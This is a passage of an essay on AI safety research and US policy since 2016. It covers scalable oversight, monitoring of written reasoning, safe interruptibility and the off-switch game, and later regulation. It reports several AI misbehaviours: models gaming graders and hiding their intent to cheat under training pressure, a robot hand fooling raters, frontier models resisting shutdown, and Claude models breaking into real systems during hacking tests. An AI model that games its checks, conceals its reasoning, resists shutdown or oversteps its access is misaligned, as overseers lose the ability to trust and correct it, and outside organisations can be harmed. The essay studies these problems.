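The usual remedy for a bad shortcut is to train the model on more cases where the shortcut fails. This may not work if the model predicts its grader well, because it adapts to each new case and still gets the full reward. Another remedy, inoculation prompting, is to tell the model during training that it may exploit the grader, so that doing so does not also teach it to disobey. This helps in part but can still have unwanted effects elsewhere.

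### Scalable oversight

These problems would matter less if people could check everything a system did. Scalable oversight means supervising a system that produces too much work, or work too difficult, for people to check it all. Bostrom's institute described the aim as getting an algorithm to behave as if under close supervision even when feedback becomes rare or stops.

Taylor emphasised a different difficulty in her MIRI talk: a person may see the work and still misjudge it. If people reward a system for good stories, it may plagiarise, since copying a passage is easier than finding where it came from. She wanted systems to produce, along with their work, a report that would help an overseer evaluate it. OpenAI met a simple version of the problem in its 2017 experiments. A simulated robot hand meant to grasp an object learned to place itself between the object and the camera, so that the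 people rating it thought it had succeeded.

In the public replies to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Request for Information on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Stephen Smith of AAAI suggested using AI to monitor AI systems, detect dangerous behaviour and shut them down safely. Much of the later research has gone in that direction. Researchers have tried having models criticise other models' answers, argue opposite sides before a human judge, and grade answers against written principles. These methods help people check more with limited attention, but they also require some trust in the model that does the checking.

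Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer, an aid to oversight that the 2016 respondents did not foresee. A person or another model can read this reasoning. It is similar to the report that Taylor wanted, but nothing guarantees that it is complete. In tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, Højmark and colleagues found that versions of o3 mentioned the grader in 30 to 32% of transcripts but aimed their final action at it in 39 to 42%, so the models must have taken some of those actions without mentioning the grader.

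Training can make a model's written reasoning a less reliable guide to its intentions. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model during training when its written reasoning revealed an intention to cheat on coding tasks. Under strong optimisation pressure, the model kept cheating but learned to hide its intention, so they recommended against applying such pressure to written reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that leading models are becoming harder to oversee and that other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning.

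Anthropic used one of those other methods, interpretability, on Claude Opus 4.8. In about 5% of sampled training episodes, it found signs that the model was representing a grader, even when neither the prompt nor the written reasoning mentioned grading.

### Interruptibility

When oversight reveals a problem, someone must be able to stop the system, and the system should have no incentive to prevent or cause a stop. The joint paper by DeepMind and Bostrom's institute dealt with how a system could accidentally acquire such an incentive while learning.

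Orseau and Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016) describes a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 1 for carrying a box in from outside and 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors. It rains half the time, and when it does, an operator has to shut the robot down and carry it in, so the robot gets no reward. A trip outside therefore earns 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay indoors, although the operator only wanted to keep it dry. The paper shows that whether this happens depends on the learning method.

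Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard methods, estimate the value of each action in each situation. Q-learning updates its estimates as if the robot will take the best available action next, even if it doesn't, while Sarsa uses the action that actually follows. Suppose the best next action is worth 10 and the operator forces a stop worth 0. Q-learning still counts 10, so the interruption has no lasting effect on its estimates. Sarsa counts 0, and the robot gradually learns to avoid places where operators intervene. Orseau and Armstrong corrected this with a small change that makes Sarsa count an action the robot might have chosen without the interruption. Operators must not interrupt every time at first, because a robot that is always stopped at the door never learns what is outside.

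"Safely Interruptible Agents" also proved a similar result for an idealised learner that no real computer could run. It left open whether the result extends to policy search, in which methods adjust behaviour directly instead of choosing actions by their estimated value. Reinforcement learning for language models mostly uses policy search, so the proofs don't cover the systems that now cause the most concern.

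A system that can plan ahead raises a further problem, because it can predict that a shutdown would interfere with its task without ever having experienced one. Taylor gave the example of a robot that has a 99.9% chance of making a sandwich and could raise that chance to 99.9999% by making sure nobody switched it off. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues asked when such a system would leave its off switch alone.

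In their model, the system can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait. Let U be the plan's value to the person, with 0 for being switched off. A person who judges correctly allows the plan if U is positive and stops it if U is negative. Waiting is therefore worth E[max(U, 0)], the average value with every loss replaced by zero, while acting at once is worth E[U]. Suppose the system assigns probability 0.8 to U = +10 and 0.2 to U = −20. Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4, and waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8. The system therefore does better by leaving the off switch alone, even without a separate instruction to do so.

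The advantage of waiting comes entirely from the system's uncertainty. If the system is sure that U is +10, waiting and acting are both worth 10. If it expects the person to make the wrong decision one time in ten, waiting is worth only 9, and it will bypass the switch. This is dangerous when the system is certain but mistaken. An uncertain system can tolerate more human error. With the earlier numbers and an error rate of e, waiting is worth 8(1 − e) − 4e = 8 − 12e, which stays above 4 until the person is wrong a third of the time.

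Bypassing the switch can sometimes be right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues thought it would be irresponsible for a car taking a toddler to preschool to offer the child an off switch. Designers also can't just make a system as uncertain as possible, because it would then have no basis for choosing which plan to propose, and the loss grows with the number of plans. The model also assumes that the person is the only source of information. If there are other sources, the system might disable the switch, find out more and decide for itself.

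Later work supports the central point but is less reassuring. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the person sends a signal about their preferences, and the system uses it to estimate U. If the person's rationality is limited, the system must be uncertain about U to leave the switch alone, but uncertainty does not guarantee that it will. Current language models are not built to maximise U in any case. Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish reported in *Incomplete tasks induce shutdown resistance in some frontier LLMs* (2026) that some leading models resist shutdown when they have not finished a task, roughly as Taylor's sandwich example would suggest.

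### Four break-ins during security tests

An off switch also depends on someone knowing when to press it. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had reached the internet during tests of their hacking ability and entered the real systems of three organisations. The company found the incidents by reviewing transcripts. It disclosed a fourth incident on 9 September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*.

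The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration connected them to the real internet. As is normal in such tests, they ran without the cyber safeguards in Anthropic's released models. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

The people who set up the tests had asked for hacking and given the models false information, but Anthropic did not think this fully explained the behaviour. It judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases. In terms of the off-switch game, the models gave too little weight to the chance that U was very negative. A system that better recognised its own uncertainty would have stopped to ask.

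This is a company's assessment of its own models. Regulators have since taken an interest in the incidents, and Anthropic has given METR access to transcripts and staff for an independent investigation, initially lasting eight weeks.

The search for the incidents was also a test of scalable oversight. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Anthropic first used AI agents to search 141,000 transcripts in which it thought Claude could have had internet access, and they missed one of the four cases now known. The company then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found no further cases. This suggests that such break-ins are rare, though the earlier miss is a reason for caution.

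## What the government did with the advice

In October 2016 the Obama administration published a strategic plan for federally funded AI research and a policy report, the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, which made 23 recommendations. The council agreed with most respondents that safety needed research, and it used some of their language. It set no budget for that research, and it thought fears of superintelligence should have little effect on policy for the time being.

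### Safety in the October report

The council wrote that nobody should deploy an AI system without "justified confidence" that it is safe and controllable. It saw the main difficulty as the move from the "closed world" of the laboratory to an open one, where a system meets things its designers did not anticipate. Andrew Moore, dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon, had told the June workshop that while algorithms remained opaque, engineers could best cope by making a long list of bad outcomes and writing specialised tests for each. The council gave the example of a photo-captioning program that was accurate on a high percentage of all pictures but labelled some close-ups of dark-skinned people "gorilla". The average hid the fault, which tests aimed at faces might have caught. Moore's method covers only outcomes that somebody thinks of, and Aguirre had warned OSTP that people cannot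 reliably work out what they have forgotten.

The council also reprinted the five problems from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, whose first author, Dario Amodei, had spoken at the workshop. The council summed them up as the problem of giving machines common sense. That description fits the robot with the wet mop, but it fits reward hacking less well, because a robot that disables its own vision may understand the situation perfectly. The language models that later learned to edit their test files did not obviously lack common sense either.

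AAAI had asked for a new discipline of AI safety engineering, with funding for research in it. In Recommendation 19, the council used the same name for the field but asked only that AI professionals, safety professionals and their societies keep working towards it, and mentioned no agency or funding. The council reasoned that engineering fields mature in stages, from talented amateurs working by intuition, through commercial practice with rules of thumb, to educated professionals with established theory. It argued that mature fields generally build safer things, and that AI practitioners could learn from work on aircraft, power plants and bridges how to verify a design and manage the remaining risk. This reasoning is sensible but incomplete. Critch had wanted AI researchers to learn from computer security as well, because an AI system, unlike a bridge, may look for ways around its designers'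 constraints.

### Would the same policies do either way?

The council's central argument was that the government's near-term policies should be "almost exactly the same" whether or not fears of superintelligence are justified. It believed general AI was at least decades away, and that the best way to prepare for speculative risks was to deal with existing security, privacy and safety problems and invest in some research on longer-term ones. It considered these steps worth taking anyway, so the government did not need to decide who was right about superintelligence.

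For most of the policies under discussion in 2016, this was nearly true. MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute took the long-term risk very seriously, yet both opposed broad regulation and asked mainly for research, some of it on existing machine learning. The argument is weaker when applied to how much research to do. Suppose ten years of safety research cost $550 million and lowered the chance of a $10 trillion disaster by one in 10,000. The research would prevent an expected loss of $1 billion, so it would be worth funding for that reason alone. If no such disaster is possible, the research would have to be justified by other benefits, such as better cars and medical software, and a smaller programme might be enough. The council recommended research on long-term challenges but did not say how much, so it did not have to answer this question.

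Other choices also depend on who is right, and increasingly so as systems become more capable:

| Decision | If the fears are unjustified | If they are justified |
|---|---|---|
| Pace of development | Delay mostly postpones benefits | Delay gives safety research time to catch up |
| Rivalry between developers | Competition brings useful products sooner | Competition rewards cutting corners on safety |
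| Publishing a model's weights | Wide access helps researchers and small firms | Nobody can recall a dangerous model that others have copied |
| Where rules apply | To products in use, such as cars | Also to training and testing, before there is a product |

MIRI and the Future of Life Institute had both raised the second of these with OSTP and suggested multinational collaborations to discourage a race. The last of these became a practical matter in 2026, when Anthropic's models entered real organisations' systems during tests. Rules that apply only to finished products would not have covered those tests.

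The argument therefore depends heavily on the forecast. If general AI is decades away, government can postpone these choices with little harm. The council called its forecast of "at least decades" the consensus of private-sector experts, but its footnote gave a range of expert opinion from 2030 to centuries away. It also cited Müller and Bostrom's survey, in which half the researchers thought there was at least a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2040. In 2016, 2030 was only 14 years away, too soon to fit the forecast, though 2040 was just about compatible with it.

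To guard against a wrong forecast, the council proposed watching for milestones. It asked a federal subcommittee to monitor AI and report regularly to senior officials (Recommendation 10). It also called for monitoring AI in other countries (Recommendation 11) and asked industry to tell the government when milestones were likely to be reached soon (Recommendation 12). Barack Obama made a similar case in a Wired interview that MIRI quoted, saying that if general intelligence began to appear over three or five decades, future generations would see it coming and "figure it out".

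Researchers had suggested three milestones to the council: success at broad, loosely structured tasks, such as cleaning a house as well as a person; a single method that could do the work of several; and transfer learning. With transfer learning, a system trained to translate English into Spanish could learn to translate Chinese into French, or to write Russian poetry, much faster. Large language models had largely reached the last two milestones by 2023, although household robots lagged behind. These warning signs came much sooner than Obama's three to five decades, but the council had not said what government should do when they appeared, so no milestone triggered new funding or rules. The council had also predicted that monitoring would become harder if competition made companies secretive. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld the model's size and training methods, citing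 competition as well as safety.

MIRI called the report "very promising" and its recommendations on general AI reasonable. Alan Bundy, an AI researcher at the University of Edinburgh, liked the same passages for nearly the opposite reason. He wrote in *Review of "Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence"* (2017) that the report "wisely ignores" concerns about the Singularity, the point at which machines surpass and supplant people. That isn't quite right, since the council proposed to watch for general AI. Both may have been able to approve because the passages committed the government to do so little.

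Bundy criticised the council for leaving hard questions to others. The council accepted that many uses of AI need explanations but did not discuss how to provide them, although a doctor cannot responsibly act on a machine's diagnosis without one. It also did not propose a way to teach the public that a program can be world-class at Go and useless at driving a car. Bundy thought people needed to understand this to have a sensible debate about the Singularity. In 2016 he saw no sign that progress towards general AI would improve in the foreseeable future, a judgement that now looks wrong.

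### Strategy 4, part by part

The companion document, the *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan*, came from NITRD, the programme through which federal agencies coordinate computing research. Its safety strategy, Strategy 4, begins with four sources of danger: surroundings too complex to test exhaustively, unpredictable behaviour in systems that keep learning after deployment, goals that do not match what the programmer intended, and variation in how people respond. The plan then calls for research under five headings, the first of which is explainability.

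Under *explainability and transparency*, they noted that methods with built-in explanations, such as decision trees, were generally less accurate than opaque ones. They wanted systems that could explain their own results. This is hard because a system can give a plausible explanation that leaves out the real reason, as versions of o3 did when they acted on a grader's preferences without mentioning the grader.

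Strategy 4 used manual vehicle controls as its model for *trust*. Users can see how such controls operate, accept what they do, audit them, rely on them and recover control when they want it. Recovering control is the closest Strategy 4 comes to Bostrom's interruptibility. The strategy did not discuss whether a system might have an incentive to keep control.

The section headed *verification and validation* covers verification and also validation, which checks whether a system meets the user's operational needs. A reward-hacking system can pass verification and fail validation. The section also calls for systems that can detect, diagnose and repair their own faults over long periods without supervision. It cites as a success a NASA program that detects anomalies in equipment. Lockheed Martin spent $70,000 testing the program on a C-130 transport plane and almost immediately recovered ten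 times that amount through lower maintenance costs and fewer delays. The program resembles the external monitor that Boeing's Beltran recommended, but on the C-130 it predicted failures in a valve, which is simpler to monitor than a system that learns.

*Security against attacks* covered the subtle alterations that worried Goodfellow and gave the example of prosthetics that fool face recognition. It also covered attackers who contaminate the training data or modify the algorithm.

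The last heading, *long-term AI safety and value alignment*, had a single paragraph, about systems that might one day rewrite their own software. The plan called for ways to check that such a system still follows its designers' original goals, to confine it during evaluation, to let it infer what users value, and to give it values that provably survive self-modification. Of these, only value learning was also among Bostrom's four priorities, though reward hacking, another of his four, is related to the mismatched goals at the start of Strategy 4. Confinement was not on his list, but it mattered sooner than the rest of the paragraph might suggest, since Anthropic's break-ins began with a test environment that should have had no internet access.

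These similarities do not show that the public replies influenced the plan. According to the federal data catalogue's entry for *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan*, the government ordered the plan on 15 June, 12 days before OSTP published its request. NITRD listed the replies among its sources, but it also directly cited papers that the respondents had been reading: *Concrete Problems* and a research agenda by Stuart Russell and two colleagues that the Future of Life Institute had promoted.

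The plan set objectives for the whole government and left agencies to pursue them within their own missions and budgets. No agency had to fund any part of Strategy 4.

### The 5% proposal

In both of its replies to OSTP, the Future of Life Institute had recommended that at least 5% of AI funding go to robustness, interpretability, value alignment and safety. Aguirre argued that safety was already a major part of research in biotechnology and nuclear systems. Unclassified federal research on AI came to about $1.1 billion in 2015, so 5% would have been about $55 million a year. That was five times the $11 million total for the institute's own grant programme, which Elon Musk backed and which funded projects lasting up to three years (Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* (2015)).

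Whether federal spending on AI safety ever reached $55 million a year depends on what counts as safety, because the federal budget has no separate line for it. The proposal's definition was broad enough to include DARPA's programmes on explainable AI, begun in 2017, and on resistance to adversarial attacks, begun in 2019. In 2018 the agency announced more than $2 billion for new and existing AI programmes over five years, or roughly $400 million a year. If a seventh of that went to explanation and robustness, DARPA alone would have reached $55 million.

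Research specifically on the safety of advanced systems received much less. In 2023 the National Science Foundation awarded $10.9 million for work on safe learning systems, through a programme co-funded by the philanthropic organisation Open Philanthropy. In 2024 Congress provided up to $10 million for the new US AI Safety Institute, part of which paid for testing and standards. Together these come to less than half of $55 million, even though federal spending on AI had grown considerably since 2015. Britain gave an initial £100 million to the task force that became its own AI safety institute.

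The Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed a DARPA-led programme on interpretability, control and robustness, but gave no funding figure. There is no published total for safety research, so its exact share of funding in 2026 cannot be calculated. The identifiable grants give little reason to think that alignment and control ever came close to 5%.

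### Regulation and those who changed their minds

The council reported a general consensus among respondents that broad regulation of AI research or practice would be inadvisable "at this time". It preferred to start with the rules that already covered a product, such as a car or drone, and adapt them if AI created new risks. Some respondents disagreed.

Toyama wanted government to sort computing systems by risk and require licensing, training and oversight for the more dangerous ones, whether or not anyone called them AI. Some would have to keep a log, like an aircraft's black box, of every decision and the reasoning behind it. He would have regulated "active" systems most heavily, meaning those that change people, things or other computers in ways that go beyond providing information. By this definition a spam filter is active and a program that discovers medical treatments is not. The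 definition does not clearly cover the system in his own story, which swings an election only by choosing which posts a social media company's users see. Toyama dealt with manipulation under a separate principle and admitted that the boundary was fuzzy.

Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin-Madison wanted developers to disclose what their advanced systems were for and how they worked. He recognised that some would hide their systems, so he proposed research on detecting powerful ones by their use of energy, chips and network bandwidth. Later rules often take a similar approach and identify the largest models by the computation used to train them, which is easier to measure than intelligence or intent.

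The organisations most worried about superintelligence later called for much stronger restrictions than Toyama had. The Future of Life Institute supported H.R. 6216, a 2020 bill to require researchers seeking federal AI grants to submit ethics statements. In March 2023 it published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. In October 2025 it organised a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely, and strong public support. Nate Soares, who had signed MIRI's 2016 reply against broad regulation, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025 with MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky. The book calls for an international halt to the development of superintelligence. The Future of Humanity Institute closed in 2024.

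This change is large but not necessarily inconsistent. Bostrom had argued against regulation because the systems of 2016 were weak. MIRI had cited uncertainty about the future and the good that AI could do in the near term. Neither argued that government should never regulate AI, and Bostrom's reason in particular weakened as systems improved. But the 2016 advice included no account of when to change course, and the council's plan for milestones had the same gap.

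### Federal policy and the states

Later administrations updated the strategic plan. NITRD collected comments on a revision in 2018, and the update, published in June 2019, added an eighth strategy on partnerships with universities, industry and allies (National Science and Technology Council's *The National Artificial Intelligence R&D Strategic Plan* (2019)). The Biden administration released the next version in May 2023. AGORA's summary of the *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* (2023) lists AI safety, ethics and international collaboration among the plan's priorities. These plans guided research but imposed no duties on developers.

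President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers training a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to inform the government and share the results of their safety tests. Recommendation 12 had called for industry to do something similar voluntarily. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, on his first day back in office.

The AI Action Plan that followed put speed and deregulation first, though it also assigned the renamed institute to evaluate leading models for national security risks. It recommended making interpretability, control and robustness priorities in the next strategic plan, so much of Strategy 4's technical programme survived. In September 2025 OSTP again asked for public comment, this time on regulatory reform (Federal Register (2025)). Respondents such as the International Center for Law & Economics (*OSTP AI Comments 2025*, 2025) now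 wrote about federal rules that restrict AI development and adoption. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

Federal agencies could still act under older laws. In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, and it reportedly sought documents on safety incidents (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, CBS News, October 2026). An existing regulator applying existing powers to a new technology is close to what the council had in mind in 2016. But consumer protection law is poorly suited to an accident during testing that harms an outside organisation and no customer.

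California and New York wrote new rules. California's legislature first passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down completely, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. A year later he signed SB 53, which relies mainly on disclosure. Since January 2026 it has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to report such incidents within 72 hours. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation, as *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) reported.

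Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, in 2026. It also requires annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, the first such requirement in any state, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026). None of the three laws creates the licences Toyama wanted, so developers don't need a state's permission to train a more powerful model.
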